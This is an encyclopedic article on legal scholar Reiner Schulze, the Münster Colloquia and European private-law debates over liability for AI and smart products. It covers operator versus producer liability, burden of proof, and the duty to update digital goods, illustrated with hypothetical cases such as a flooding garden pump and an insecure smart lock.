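# Reiner Schulze on European private-law liability for artificial intelligence

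## Reiner Schulze, the Münster Colloquia and the basic terms of liability law

Reiner Schulze (born 6 October 1948) is a German legal historian and a scholar of European private law, the rules that European Union (EU) countries share on contracts, property and compensation between private persons and firms. Since 2015 he has helped run the Münster Colloquia, a series of conferences on EU law and the digital economy, and edit the books that follow them. Three of the ten conferences dealt mainly with artificial intelligence (AI). He has written most of his work on liability for AI with Sebastian Lohsse, a law professor at Münster, and Dirk Staudenmayer, an official of the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation.

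### From legal history to digital law

Schulze studied law at the Free University of Berlin from 1968 to 1973. He earned his doctorate (1976) and his habilitation (1983), the further qualification German universities traditionally expect of a professor, in Frankfurt. After several years as a stand-in professor, he won a chair at Trier in 1989 in civil law and German and modern European legal history. He moved to Münster in 1994. According to the University of Münster's *Professor Dr. Reiner Schulze*, he held his chair there until March 2017 and directed two institutes, one for international business law and one for legal history. He was also a judge at the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, a regional appeal court, from 1996 to 2005.

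Schulze has worked mostly on contract law, but he also has a background in liability law. He joined the supervisory board of the European Centre of Tort and Insurance Law in Vienna in 2000, and his Academia Europaea member profile, *Reiner Schulze*, lists European tort law (the law of compensation for harm outside contracts) among his fields.

The fullest account of Schulze's part in building European contract law is in the volume for his seventieth birthday, *Researches in European Private Law and Beyond* (Janssen and Schulte-Nölke 2020). In it, the Italian jurist Salvatore Patti describes a research programme that starts from the *ius commune*, the learned law that jurists across Europe shared before each nation wrote its own code. Schulze used history and the comparison of legal systems to look for material for a new common European private law. In his view the two methods belong together,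 because comparing two legal systems properly includes asking how each of them developed.

Patti counts Schulze among the protagonists of the field from its beginnings, and Matthias Lehmann, who edited a commentary on European business law with him, credits him with making Münster known in the field. Their praise should be discounted somewhat, since both are friends writing in a book whose two editors call Schulze their academic teacher, but the institutional record supports it. Academia Europaea lists him as executive director of Münster's Centre of European Private Law from 1997 to 2012, and he was president of the European Law Faculties Association in 2012 and 2013.

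Lehmann's chapter also helps to explain why the digital economy attracted scholars like Schulze. For decades, specialists in European private law had concentrated on general contract law, but the member states resisted the resulting proposals. The Commission then turned to narrower laws for newer kinds of contract, such as those for digital services, and this gave them legislation to discuss.

### How the Münster Colloquia work

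The first colloquium took place on 1 and 2 October 2015 and dealt with 3D printing, the sharing economy and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection). Later colloquia have closely followed the EU's legislative agenda. The second analysed in detail the Commission's December 2015 proposal for a directive on digital content, and the tenth examined model contract clauses under the Data Act, the EU's law on access to data from connected products.

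| No. | Conference | Topic | Volume | AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2015 | Digital revolution: challenges for contract law in practice | 2016 | No |
| 2 | 2016 | Contracts for the supply of digital content | 2017 | No |
| 3 | 2017 | Trading data in the digital economy | 2017 | No |
| 4 | April 2018 | Liability for robotics and in the Internet of Things | 2019 | Yes |
| 5 | 2019 | Data as counter-performance (paying with personal data) | 2020 | No |
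| 6 | 2021 | Smart products | 2022 | In part |
| 7 | 2022 | Liability for AI | 2023 | Yes |
| 8 | January 2024 | Private law and the Data Act | 2024 | No |
| 9 | January 2025 | AI-contracting (contracts that AI systems conclude) | 2026 | Yes |
| 10 | November 2025 | Model contract clauses under the Data Act | None yet found | No |

The University of Münster's official list, *Münster Colloquia on EU Law and the Digital Economy*, includes no colloquium for 2026. This is weak evidence that none took place, because in July 2026 the list still showed the November 2025 meeting as upcoming.

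The format of the colloquia has hardly changed. Each runs from around lunchtime on a Thursday to around lunchtime on Friday. Speakers give short papers in groups, with a discussion after each group, and a panel closes the programme. Attendance is free. The University of Münster's *Liability for Robotics and in the Internet of Things* (2018), the programme of the fourth colloquium, lists Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer as organisers and gives Schulze's own e-mail address for registration. Schulze gave the welcome, Staudenmayer reported on the discussions at EU level and Lohsse closed the colloquium. By 2025 Lohsse was giving the welcome and Schulze the concluding remarks.

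The university describes the audience as lawyers from academia and practice, policy makers from the EU and its member states, and representatives of interested groups. In April 2018 all nine papers on liability came from professors, working in six countries. The programme lists officials from the Commission, the European Parliament and the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, Münster's state, as members of the panel. It lists no company or consumer association, though it leaves room for further names.

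Interest groups are easier to find in the University of Münster's *AI-Contracting* (2025), the programme for the January 2025 meeting. Its panel on whether the EU should adopt a United Nations model law on automated contracting included the European consumer organisation BEUC and three business associations: SMEunited for small firms, Ecommerce Europe for online sellers and HDE for German retailers. The university's *Model Contract Clauses under the Data Act* (2025) lists the Belgian business association Beltug and the French regulator Arcep on the November 2025 panel. Academics still gave nearly all the papers at both meetings, so the volumes are mostly scholarship, and readers get industry and consumer views largely through the professors' interpretation of them.

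The German legal publisher Nomos publishes a book from each conference. For the fourth colloquium, the speakers met in April 2018, the editors signed the preface in October, and the 235-page volume is dated 2019. It opens with a joint introduction by the three organisers, followed by nine chapters by the speakers and one by Georg Borges, who was not listed in the programme. It ends with a report on a working group of German justice ministries. The ninth volume, *AI-Contracting* (2026), took longer. Münster's November 2025 programme already advertised it as new, but a bookseller's record gives its publication date as 20 March 2026, fourteen months after the conference.

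### The European Law Institute

The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent association founded in 2011, is a partner of the colloquia. Its academics, judges and practising lawyers work to improve European law. The ELI's Digital Law group dates from mid-2015. Schulze co-chaired it with Alberto De Franceschi of the University of Ferrara until spring 2018, when Christoph Busch of Osnabrück replaced Schulze.

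In those first years the colloquia contributed more to the group's work than the group did to the colloquia. De Franceschi and Schulze (2019), in *Digital Revolution*, a volume of papers from a conference the group held in Italy, recall that the first Münster meeting was the basis for the group's first work programme. The formal partnership came later. According to the European Law Institute's *Digital Law SIG* ("special interest group"), the group supported the January 2024 colloquium and co-hosted the one in January 2025. By then Schulze had long left the chair, which Busch now shares with André Janssen, one of the two editors of the birthday volume.

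Schulze has also sat on the ELI's Council, and Münster's staff record lists him as a member since 2011. He stood again in 2017. In his candidate statement, printed in the European Law Institute's *2017 Council Elections Brochure* (2017), he promised to advance the institute's work on digital law. He attended the new Council's meeting that September. The European Law Institute's *28 New Council Members Elected during the 2023 ELI Annual Conference* (2023) does not list him, but that election filled only some of the seats, and it is unclear whether he still holds one.

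### Who speaks in the joint texts

Schulze's own views on liability for AI are hard to separate from those of his co-authors. The main text is the introduction by Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019) to the fourth volume, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*. It is about who should pay when an autonomous system causes damage, and it does not identify which of the three wrote which parts.

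A note on its first page lists Lohsse and Schulze as professors at Münster's Centre for European Private Law. Staudenmayer was head of the contract law unit in the Commission's department for justice and consumers, and an honorary professor at Münster. The note adds that the text expresses "only the personal opinion of the authors" and does not bind the Commission.

Staudenmayer co-wrote the introduction while the Commission was considering whether to change liability law, and it describes in some detail the tasks of the expert group that was to advise on this. It is therefore a well-informed guide to the Commission's thinking, though quoting it as Commission policy would be a mistake. Because it is not the work of three detached observers, it is probably not the place to look for the harshest criticism of the Commission.

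The 2019 introduction by De Franceschi and Schulze, which has no Commission author, also covers liability for AI, with separate parts on producers and operators (an operator is the person who runs a system and benefits from running it). The two introductions take very similar positions on who should make the rules. Both reject separate national solutions because digital activity is cross-border or, as both put it with slight variations, borderless. Both describe worldwide rules as preferable but unrealistic, given the interests of China and the United States, and argue for EU rules instead. Schulze is the only author the two texts share. This doesn't prove that he drafted the passage, but it is good evidence that he holds the view himself.

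Where no such parallel exists, the careful attribution is to all three editors. Gerhard Wagner is responsible for his own chapter on robots, and Gerald Spindler for his on the liability of users. When the editors cite a chapter in a footnote, they are referring the reader to its discussion, which does not mean they endorse its conclusion.

### The basic terms

Suppose a woman buys a robotic lawn mower from a garden centre. A week later it stops recognising the edge of her lawn, drives through a gap in the hedge and injures the neighbour.

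The garden centre promised the woman a working mower in their contract. If she demands a repair or her money back, she relies on *contractual liability*, which one party to a contract owes the other for failing to deliver what it promised. The neighbour has no contract with anyone involved, so his claim rests on *non-contractual liability*, or tort law, the duties to compensate that the law imposes between people whether or not they have ever dealt with each other. Most of the debate about AI and accidents concerns claims like his.

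He could first seek compensation from the woman. Under *fault liability* she owes it only if she acted carelessly or on purpose, for instance if she saw the mower malfunction the day before and let it run anyway. If she did everything a sensible person would do, he gets nothing from her. Under *strict liability* she would have to pay however careful she was, because she ran the mower and it hurt him.

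Legislators have mostly reserved strict liability for particular dangers. Lohsse and colleagues trace its rise to the industrial revolution, when steam trains threw sparks into the fields and forests beside the track and statutes made liability independent of fault. Legislators later extended it to cars, aircraft and nuclear power stations. One of the main questions of the 2019 volume is whether strict liability should also apply to some AI systems.

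The neighbour could also claim against the manufacturer. *Product liability* makes a producer pay for damage caused by a defect in its product. Under the EU's rules, the neighbour does not have to show that anyone at the factory was careless, but the mower must have been defective. If it was as safe as people were entitled to expect, the claim fails.

Each of these claims depends on facts, and the *burden of proof* decides who loses when nobody can establish them. Suppose the mower's software changed overnight and no expert can reconstruct why it left the lawn. The neighbour recovers nothing if he must prove the defect, but the manufacturer pays if it must prove that there was none. In practice, the burden of proof can matter as much as the choice between fault and strict liability. The editors expect it to matter more with AI, because systems that keep learning are hard to predict and a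 connected device may depend on many suppliers at once.

The last term is the *directive*, the EU's usual instrument in this field. A directive obliges the member states to reach a certain result and leaves them to choose how. Each parliament has to transpose it (write it into national law) by a deadline, and courts then apply the national statute in disputes between private parties. Patti points out that Germany worked its consumer rules into its Civil Code, while France and Italy put theirs in separate legislation. A country may protect people better than the EU requires if the directive aims at minimum harmonisation, but not if it aims at full harmonisation.

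The neighbour's two claims therefore have different origins. National statutes on product liability all derive from the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, so his claim against the manufacturer would be much the same in Münster as in Milan. Strict liability for people who run dangerous machines has developed mainly in national law, as Lohsse and colleagues note, so his claim against the woman next door could depend on which country they live in.

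## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm: the argument of the 2019 volume

When Lohsse and colleagues wrote their introduction in 2018, the EU had no liability rules specific to AI. The European Parliament had asked for some in February 2017, in a resolution that also raised the idea of making robots legal persons. The Commission had set up an expert group with two branches, one to examine the 1985 Product Liability Directive and the other to examine liability for new technologies as a whole. The editors divide their argument in much the same way, asking first how far the producer of an AI system should be liable for the harm it causes, and then whether the operator or user should be liable as well.

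The editors begin with the example of a water pump. Farmers once worked pumps by hand or with animals, and later ran them on electricity. Now a pump can connect to the cloud, where software decides which plants to water and when to buy water at the lowest price. The editors see two main risks in such machines: the pump may learn to do something harmful that nobody predicted, and after an accident it may be impossible to find out which of the firms behind its sensors, data and services caused the damage.

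Herbert Zech, who wrote the volume's chapter on the risks of autonomous systems, points out in *Liability for AI* (2021) that learning moves part of the control over a system from its programmer to whoever trains it, and that the trainer may be a separate company. This complicates the editors' choice between producer and operator, because a firm that supplies bad training data may be neither.

The editors want rules that compensate victims fairly and quickly, since people who don't trust the technology won't use it. They also don't want the rules to discourage firms from making smart products or customers from buying them. These aims conflict to some extent because somebody has to pay the compensation, and the editors see who finally bears the cost as a key question.

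### Why European rules

The editors would leave the task to the EU mainly because different national laws would hinder trade in smart products. Their example is Amazon's Echo Dot loudspeaker, the best-selling product on Amazon.com in the Christmas season of 2017.

This is a good argument about producers, because a company that sells the same pump in every member state gains a lot from a single set of rules. It is weaker about operators, most of whom run their machines in one place. Someone watering a garden in Münster does not need to know what Italian law would require of her. The editors concede that strict liability for operators, which has so far been mainly a national matter, would be new for the EU. They leave open whether digitalisation matters enough to the EU's internal market to justify introducing it.

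### What the 1985 directive left unclear

The EU already had a law on producers' liability, and the editors ask how well it fits AI. The 1985 directive defined products as movables and added electricity. If a mistake in the code made a connected device cause damage, it was unclear whether the programmer would be liable, because code might not count as a movable. The answer depended partly on which language version of the directive a lawyer read. According to Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, the German version uses the term movable *things*, which the German Civil Code understands as physical objects, while the English word leaves more room for software. Lawyers widely agreed that the maker of a finished device was liable for faulty software built into it. The doubt mainly concerned firms that supplied software or data separately.

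A victim also had to prove a defect, and lawyers disagree about the test for it. One test is what consumers expect. Wagner objects that most people simply expect "safety" and have never thought about how much of it they would pay for, so he prefers to compare costs and benefits. Suppose a sensor that shuts off a pump on waterlogged ground costs 15 euros, and without it one pump in 1,000 causes a flood costing 20,000 euros. The sensor then saves an average of 20 euros per pump, so a pump without it is defective. If only one pump in 2,000 causes such a flood, the saving is 10 euros and the maker may leave the sensor out.

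This works for a missing part, but it is harder to say what makes a learned decision defective. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018), a summary of the research behind Wagner's chapter in the volume, explains why he rejects comparing self-driving cars with a careful human driver. Algorithms outperform people in many ways, but the accidents they still cause are different from the ones human drivers cannot avoid. If courts instead compared algorithms with each other, only the best one on the market would pass, and every other manufacturer would pay the full cost of its accidents, which would make fair competition difficult.

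At the colloquium, Jean-Sébastien Borghetti asked whether defectiveness is an appropriate notion for AI. In his chapter, he also considers comparing the overall results of two algorithms and not just their behaviour in one situation. That would be fairer to a system that has a good record but failed once. But victims would need accident figures for thousands of devices, which only manufacturers are likely to have.

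### The case for making the operator pay

The editors argue that product liability is not enough on its own. Many risks depend on how, and how much, somebody uses an AI system, and a victim can hardly trace them to a defect. The editors draw a comparison with road traffic, where lawyers generally accept that a car's user or operator should be strictly liable in addition to the manufacturer. They think the same should in principle apply to driverless cars.

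The editors then consider the objection that it is unfair to hold an operator responsible when a self-learning system behaves in ways she could not have predicted. They find this "highly doubtful" because, in their view, she created the increased risk by continuing to run the system and benefited from it.

This position is firmer than the one the editors take four pages earlier, where they write that it is "far from sure" whether strict liability is an appropriate way to deal with the risks of AI, and that the problem arguably calls for more than another category of strict liability. They are equally cautious about producer liability, which they say is "by no means" clearly the right answer. The passages are compatible if the editors mean that the law needs some operator liability but that its form and reach are uncertain. Quoting only the later passage overstates how committed they were.

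### A flooded house under the law of 2019

Suppose Anna has a self-learning pump in her garden. It reads soil sensors, gets forecasts from an online weather service and has learned to water at night, when water is cheap. One night in July 2019 it runs for seven hours. The water runs downhill into her neighbour Ben's home and does 20,000 euros of damage. Anna was asleep, and she had followed the manual and installed every update. Experts cannot tell whether the cause was a sensor, the forecast or something the pump had learned.

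Ben could first bring a claim against Anna for fault. He would have to prove the damage, its cause and that she had breached a duty of care, and on these facts he probably could not prove the breach. If the pump had soaked his lawn the week before and she had ignored his complaint, he would have a good chance of recovering the full 20,000 euros.

Where they live matters too. Wagner describes French law as having something like a general rule of strict liability for things, and he considers it evident that the rule covers physical digital systems. In France, then, Ben could probably make Anna pay without showing that she was careless. German law imposes strict liability only for particular dangers such as cars and aircraft, and garden pumps are not among them. (Some countries, including Germany, also have special rules between neighbouring landowners that can provide compensation without fault.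 The example leaves these aside.)

Ben's second possible claim is against the manufacturer. The 1985 directive covered damage to property only if the property was for private use, as Ben's house is. It also excluded the first 500 euros of property damage, so in Germany, where the statute deducts that sum, Ben could recover at most 19,500 euros.

To get compensation from the manufacturer, Ben would have to prove that the pump was defective and that the defect caused the flood. He could argue that people are entitled to expect a pump to stop before it floods a neighbouring house, and a court might well agree. The manufacturer could reply that the pump was probably free of the defect when it went on sale and learned the dangerous behaviour later. Ben's best answer would be that a pump able to learn such behaviour was unsafe from the start. Even then, the manufacturer could avoid liability by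 proving that nobody could have discovered the risk with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If the cause was a wrong forecast, it was doubtful whether the directive treated the forecast as a product.

Under the operator liability that the editors suggest, Ben would need to show only that the water came from Anna's pump, and she would owe him 20,000 euros, subject to any threshold or cap. Zech observes that it is always possible to identify the robot that was the immediate source of physical harm, even if nobody can identify everyone who influenced it. This advantage of operator liability directly addresses the editors' worry that causes are hard to trace when many firms are involved. But Anna would then have to find out whether the manufacturer or the weather service should reimburse her. Zech warns that if the operator pays and nobody can trace the firm that supplied the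 faulty data, that firm has less reason to be careful.

### Is the operator the right person to pay?

The editors' reply defeats the objection about predictability, because strict liability has never required a person to foresee the particular accident. The owner of a car pays when its brakes fail without warning, so it would be odd to excuse the owner of a pump because its software behaved unexpectedly.

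The reply may not give a good positive reason to choose the operator, because the two facts that the editors mention are true of the manufacturer as well. The manufacturer also created the risk, by designing a pump that learns, and it also benefits, because it was paid for the pump.

The reply also assumes that the risk has increased, but the smart pump may well cause fewer floods than an ordinary timer, which would have watered Ben's side of the garden in heavy rain. Buiten and Pullen (2022), in *Towards a Liability Framework for AI in Europe*, argue that using AI is generally safer and need not involve the inherent dangers for which strict liability exists. Soyer and Tettenborn, in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, would introduce strict liability for death and personal injury and a special fault-based regime for harm to dignity or reputation. They would leave other losses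 under existing law because they think AI does not add enough risk to justify new rules. Existing law would therefore cover Ben's flood, though he would have a strict liability claim if the water had injured him.

Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at the Humboldt University of Berlin, makes the most developed case against the editors' position. In his chapter in the 2019 volume, he already describes control as moving from users to manufacturers, and he calls the manufacturer the "best cost avoider", the party that can prevent accidents most cheaply. He clearly disagrees with the editors in his 2022 article, though a reader could think he supports them because they cite his chapter when they propose operator liability. Their footnote mistakenly gives the chapter the title of Zech's.

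Wagner argues that if liability exists to prevent harm, it should fall on people who can prevent it. Unlike the driver of an ordinary car, the "driver" of an autonomous one does not choose its speed or direction. Wagner compares her to a bus passenger, whom nobody would hold liable for the bus's accidents. The manufacturer wrote the software and can usually keep making it safer through updates. Buiten and two co-authors (2022) likewise find that autonomous systems shift control from users towards producers.

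An operator can still control only how much she uses the system. Economists of law regard strict liability's effect on usage as one of its main advantages, because someone who has to pay for all the harm an activity causes will give it up when it isn't worth the risk. Wagner accepts this but thinks a manufacturer that has to pay for accidents can achieve the same effect by charging heavy users more, much as car insurers already do. He concludes that, for preventing harm, "nothing argues in favour of operator liability". Users would still be liable for their own carelessness and under existing strict liability rules, such as those for cars.

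This argument is strong in Anna's case, because she cannot inspect what her pump has learned and her only sure precaution is to turn it off. Zech, who favors strict liability much more than Wagner does, makes a similar concession. He values strict liability for new technology chiefly because it leaves the decision about risk to the people who know most about it, and he says that this does not apply to consumers with no special knowledge.

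The argument is much less convincing for businesses. Wagner's bus passenger is not liable, but the bus company, which resembles an operator, may be. The company decides how many buses to run, on which roads and how often to service them. A firm that runs 500 delivery robots makes the same sort of decisions and collects accident data that a householder never sees. Control can also be split among producers. Wagner's chapter discusses "unbundled" products, whose hardware and software come from different companies. In *Liability Rules for AI Related Harm* (2022), Faure and two co-authors consider it outdated to assume that the manufacturer controls the risk, because software developers and operators may also cause the harm.

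Liability can also serve to spread the cost of accidents. Zech says that strict liability for car owners in Germany mainly does this, and does little to reduce accidents. With compulsory insurance, every owner pays a premium and the insurer compensates the victim, whether or not the owner could have avoided the crash. This is a better defence of operator liability for householders than the one the editors give, because it applies even if Anna has no control over the pump, provided she is insured.

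The editors' reply is therefore persuasive for firms that run AI systems on a large scale, but for private owners it depends on insurance. The Commission's expert group drew a similar line in 2019. As Out-Law reported, it recommended strict liability for whoever controls the risk of AI that operates in "non-private environments" and may cause significant harm. Anna's garden would probably fall outside that rule. Despite Wagner's criticism of operator liability, a study for the European Parliament (2025) again recommends making a single operator strictly liable for high-risk systems.

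### The choices the editors leave open

The editors explain what a legislator would have to decide, but they do not draft a rule. The largest choice is between a general clause for all dangerous AI and separate rules for sectors such as road traffic and medicine. A general clause would cover new inventions without a new law each time, but it is vague, and the editors worry that it could make every use of AI in a smartphone subject to strict liability. Sector rules can build on long experience, with cars for instance, but they always lag behind the technology because legislators need time to study each new risk.

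The contributors differ on this too. Ernst Karner uses self-driving cars to discuss the need for a general rule of risk-based liability. Gerald Spindler makes a case for strict liability for AI products and ends with a hybrid of strict liability, contract and negligence. He treats users and operators separately. Bernhard Koch titles one part of his chapter "One Size Does Not Fit All".

A legislator would also have to decide which losses count. The rule could cover only death and injury, or also property damage and purely financial loss, and it could protect only people or companies too. A threshold would exclude small claims, and a cap would limit the largest ones. Zech favours caps because they let insurers calculate what they might have to pay. Ben would recover nothing under a rule limited to personal injury, and only half his loss under a cap of 10,000 euros.

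Defences may matter even more. The editors ask whether a producer or operator should escape liability by showing that it met all safety standards, downloaded all updates or did everything else it could. Anna had installed every update, so if she could use such a defence, Ben would lose again. A generous defence would bring strict liability close to fault liability with the burden of proof reversed. The editors do not answer this question. They also do not decide whether the victim should have to prove a defect or wrongful conduct, or whether the damage alone should be enough.

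They are clearer about insurance, and write that strict liability for mobile autonomous systems will probably not survive without it, whether voluntary or compulsory. In his chapter, Georg Borges examines compulsory insurance for operators and for manufacturers, as well as public or collective funds to compensate victims. He sees disadvantages in replacing liability with such funds, but some potential for them while the technology is being introduced.

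### Old concepts in layers

The editors conclude in their introduction that the digital age probably does not require "completely new answers", because a careful readjustment of traditional concepts will probably be enough. They list fault liability, strict liability in certain sectors, product liability, vicarious liability (liability for the acts of one's helpers), compulsory insurance and compensation funds. Since none of these will probably be sufficient alone, they recommend combining them in layers, with a different mixture for each sector.

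The editors rely on what speakers said at the conference, where lawyers gave all the papers. This is reasonable support for the view that the legal tools are flexible, but weaker support for the view that they will be sufficient, which depends on how AI develops and what accidents it causes. The editors seem aware of this, since they call for lawyers to work with economists and IT specialists and say that the law will have to cover developments nobody yet knows about. Like the editors, Wagner wants to keep to familiar tools and rejects legal personality for robots, because a robot without money of its own could not compensate anyone, and victims would bear costs that manufacturers and operators escaped. The *European Review of Private Law* later reviewed the volume.

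The layered approach is easiest to apply where a sector already has its own regime. For a self-driving car, a legislator can keep the owner's strict liability and compulsory insurance and improve the claim against the manufacturer. Garden equipment has no comparable regime. Unless a legislator creates one or adopts a general clause, Ben has only the fault liability and product liability claims he already had in 2019.

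## What sellers of smart products and AI owe their buyers

Ben, whose house the pump flooded, had no contract with anyone who made or sold it, but Anna had one with the shop. If her pump keeps flooding the garden, she has rights against the shop under contract law, Schulze's main field.

Schulze's own views are easier to find on this subject than on liability for accidents. In 2019 he published an article on the EU's new rules for digital content in the *Zeitschrift für Europäisches Privatrecht*, and he comments on the matching sections of the German Civil Code. *Europäisches Vertragsrecht* (2021), a textbook on European contract law that he wrote with Zoll, credits him with the chapters on what the parties owe each other and on what happens when they fail to perform. With Staudenmayer and Jonathon Watson he also edits *EU Digital Law* (2025), an article-by-article commentary of more than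 1,100 pages.

The main text on smart products is again jointly written. In *Smart Products*, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2022) introduce the papers of the sixth Münster Colloquium. Several of their footnotes cite Schulze's own work, which helps show which arguments he had already made himself.

### How two directives divide smart products

The EU adopted the two Digital Contract Directives on 20 May 2019. They have applied since 1 January 2022, according to the European Commission's *Digital contracts for Europe*. Both protect consumers who deal with businesses and, with some exceptions, aim at full harmonisation.

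The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771* (2019), known as the Sale of Goods Directive, covers physical goods. It also covers the software and online services that the goods need to perform their functions, if the sales contract includes them, even when another company provides them. In cases of doubt, the law presumes that the software is part of the sale. *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), the Digital Content Directive, covers most other digital content and services.

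The second directive gives examples in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. If a smartwatch works only with an app on the owner's phone, the seller of the watch is responsible for both, even though the owner downloads the app separately. If she later downloads a game, she makes a separate contract and has to complain to its supplier.

The editors call a product smart if it contains or is connected with digital content or a digital service, whether or not it needs them to work. This makes their term wider than the category in the Sale of Goods Directive. A fridge with a camera and an app cools food without the app, so the app may fall under the Digital Content Directive. But a buyer who chose that model for its camera could reasonably argue that showing her what is inside is one of the fridge's functions. The Council of the European Union (2018), which represents the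 member states' governments, thought the line was much easier to draw by looking at the content of the sales contract than by using a purely functional test, though it accepted that there was still room for interpretation.

The Digital Content Directive applies to AI that a company sells separately from goods. The editors write that it covers "complex forms of AI" as well as simple smart-home applications. They give this point only one sentence, but the directive's definitions support it. Digital content means data produced and supplied in digital form, and a digital service lets the consumer create, process, store or access such data. Neither definition depends on whether a programmer wrote the software's rules or the software learned them. The directive therefore covers a chatbot subscription, as well as a free chatbot whose provider uses the customer's personal data for advertising. It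 excludes healthcare, gambling and financial services, so AI investment advice may fall outside it.

The main question under both directives is conformity. The product must match what the trader promised in the contract. It must also be fit for the normal purposes of its type and have the qualities, including security, that a consumer may reasonably expect, taking advertising into account. The editors observe that this objective standard has more weight than in the EU's 1999 consumer sales law.

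Applying the standard to AI raises the same problem that Wagner and Borghetti found with defects, because it is unclear what a system should be compared with. If every translation program makes some mistakes, a customer can hardly complain about one mistake. If a program is the first of its kind, nobody knows yet what is normal, and the customer may have to rely mostly on the trader's advertising.

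### The duty to supply updates

Under traditional sales law, a seller has met its obligations if the goods work properly on delivery. This rule doesn't suit software, because a camera that was safe when sold becomes unsafe once somebody finds a way to hack it. Both directives therefore require the trader to supply updates after the sale. The Council of the European Union called this duty one of the major innovations in the new sales law, and Schulze and Zoll list it among the new concepts that shape European contract law.

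The trader must supply any updates it promised, as well as any needed to keep the product in conformity, whether or not it promised them. The editors stress that this duty covers more than security updates. For example, if a heating app no longer works on current phones because technology has changed, the trader may have to adapt it. A faulty update is itself a breach. The editors add that a trader will often have to monitor technical developments constantly to know whether an update is due.

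How long the duty lasts depends on the product and on the way the trader supplies its digital part.

| | One act of supply, such as installed software | Continuous supply, such as a cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Goods with digital elements | As long as the consumer may reasonably expect | Two years from delivery, or longer if the contract provides for longer supply |
| Other digital content and services | As long as the consumer may reasonably expect | As long as the contract provides for supply |

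The editors see the distinction between the two columns as a new structural element in European contract law, and cite Schulze's 2019 article for it. National laws usually sort contracts into types such as sales and services. The new distinction cuts across those types and affects how long the trader is liable and who has to prove what.

The difference between a single act of supply and continuous supply could be important for AI that learns. Suppose a door camera starts to confuse its owner with her neighbour sixteen months after she bought it. If the recognition software came with the camera in a single act of supply, the seller is liable only if the fault already existed at delivery or the seller failed to supply an update. The law presumes that a fault existed at delivery only if it appears within a year (two in some countries). If the recognition runs as a continuous cloud service, the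 seller is also liable for faults that arise later in the supply period, and has to prove that the service was in conformity. The rule for continuous supply suits learning systems much better, because it doesn't matter when the system learned the mistake.

The phrase "reasonably expect" leaves a lot of room for dispute. According to the recitals, the update period may outlast the trader's ordinary liability, particularly for security updates. The editors accept that a flexible period suits a wide range of products but regret the loss of legal certainty. They suggest that scholars, and then increasingly the courts, should work out groups of typical cases.

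The trader must also tell the consumer about each update. She is free not to install it, but if she does not install it within a reasonable time, the trader is no longer liable for faults that result only from the missing update. This holds only if the trader told her about the update and the consequences of not installing it, so merely announcing a new version would not be enough. The trader also remains liable if she did not install the update because of poor instructions.

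German lawyers distinguish a true duty from an *Obliegenheit*, a step that a person has to take only to protect her own position. The editors classify the warning about consequences as an *Obliegenheit*. A trader who omits the warning loses a defence, but the consumer can't sue to get it or claim damages for its absence. The editors regard announcing the update as a true duty, though probably one ancillary to supplying the update. They cite Schulze's commentary on the Civil Code for this view and note that another German author, Schneider, considers the announcement a primary duty.

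### When the trader changes the product

Updates keep a product up to the required standard. A trader may also want to replace the old version with a new one, partly to avoid maintaining both, while the customer may prefer the version she knows. Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive governs such changes, but only for continuous supply. The contract must permit the change and give a valid reason for it, and the customer must not have to pay extra. She can end the contract if the change restricts her access to the product or her use of it.

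According to the editors, Article 19 covers only changes that preserve the essence of the product. Suppose the provider of an AI writing assistant replaces the model behind it with one that is better in general but worse at the legal German that one subscriber needs. A court following the editors' reading would have to decide whether she still has essentially the same product, and it isn't obvious how it would decide.

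The editors also find the requirement of a valid reason too abstract to settle particular cases. They ask whether the ban on extra cost would stop a provider from demanding more personal data, and whether the consumer must cooperate with the change or only tolerate it. In her chapter, Karin Sein of the University of Tartu considers whether a similar right to modify exists for goods with digital elements.

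### The gaps the editors find

The trader who made the contract with the consumer has the duty to update. For goods this is often a shop, and few shops can write software for the cameras they sell. The editors call this a "particularly burdensome deficit". They ask whether and how consumers should be able to claim directly against the manufacturer, but they don't propose a rule. According to the European Union's recitals on digital content, member states are free to create claims against developers.

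The EU's choice has some merit, because the buyer knows the shop and has a contract with it, while the manufacturer may be on another continent. A shop that has to refund its customers can seek redress further up the supply chain. A large retailer can also stop stocking products that their makers neglect, but a small shop has much less influence.

Lohsse and colleagues' volume includes chapters by Hans Schulte-Nölke and Christiane Wendehorst that discuss who should supply the updates, and a statement by Gerhard Schomburg on whether to extend the producer's obligations. Schomburg represented the German justice ministry on the panel in June 2021. The conference programme, the University of Münster's *Smart Products* (2021), also lists the digital industry association Bitkom and the consumer federation vzbv.

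A trader can also avoid the duty altogether if, when they make the contract, it specifically tells the consumer how the product departs from the normal standard and she expressly and separately accepts this. The recitals allow her to accept by ticking a box. The editors object that this makes it very easy for traders to escape the duty, and they doubt that the EU's Court of Justice will demand more, although recitals do not bind it. The rule does give consumers some protection, since a box for the general terms and conditions would not be enough, and the seller has to draw attention to the missing updates while the customer can still buy something else. But the editors are right to worry, because most people tick boxes without reading them.

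The last large gap is damages. The directives entitle consumers to have the product put right, to pay less or to end the contract. Since 31 July 2026, a repair of goods also extends the seller's liability once by 12 months. But the directives leave damages to national law. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Content Directive included a basic rule on them, but the adopted directive left it out. Every member state allows damages in some form, but the conditions differ, including whether the trader must be at fault and whether the trader must pay for consequential losses.

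The editors think this is particularly important for updates. Ending the contract is little help to a customer who can't find a comparable product, but the threat of damages gives the trader a good reason to supply the update. Schulze very probably agrees, since the editors cite his 2019 article for this view. The editors add that the differences also hurt businesses, which can't easily tell how much they might owe in another country.

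### A smart lock without a security update

Schulte-Nölke's chapter uses a smart lock as a practical example, which illustrates well how the rules work together. Suppose Jonas buys one from a hardware shop for 200 euros in January 2025. It has no keyhole and opens only with the manufacturer's app. In July 2026 a researcher shows that anyone near the door can open the lock with a laptop. The manufacturer has lost interest in the model and never writes an update.

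The lock doesn't work without the app, so the Sale of Goods Directive covers both. A lock that strangers can open is less secure than locks normally are. A court would also almost certainly find that buyers may expect updates for longer than eighteen months. So the shop has broken the contract, even though it could not have written the update. Jonas does not have to prove that the flaw existed when he bought the lock, because the missing update is the breach.

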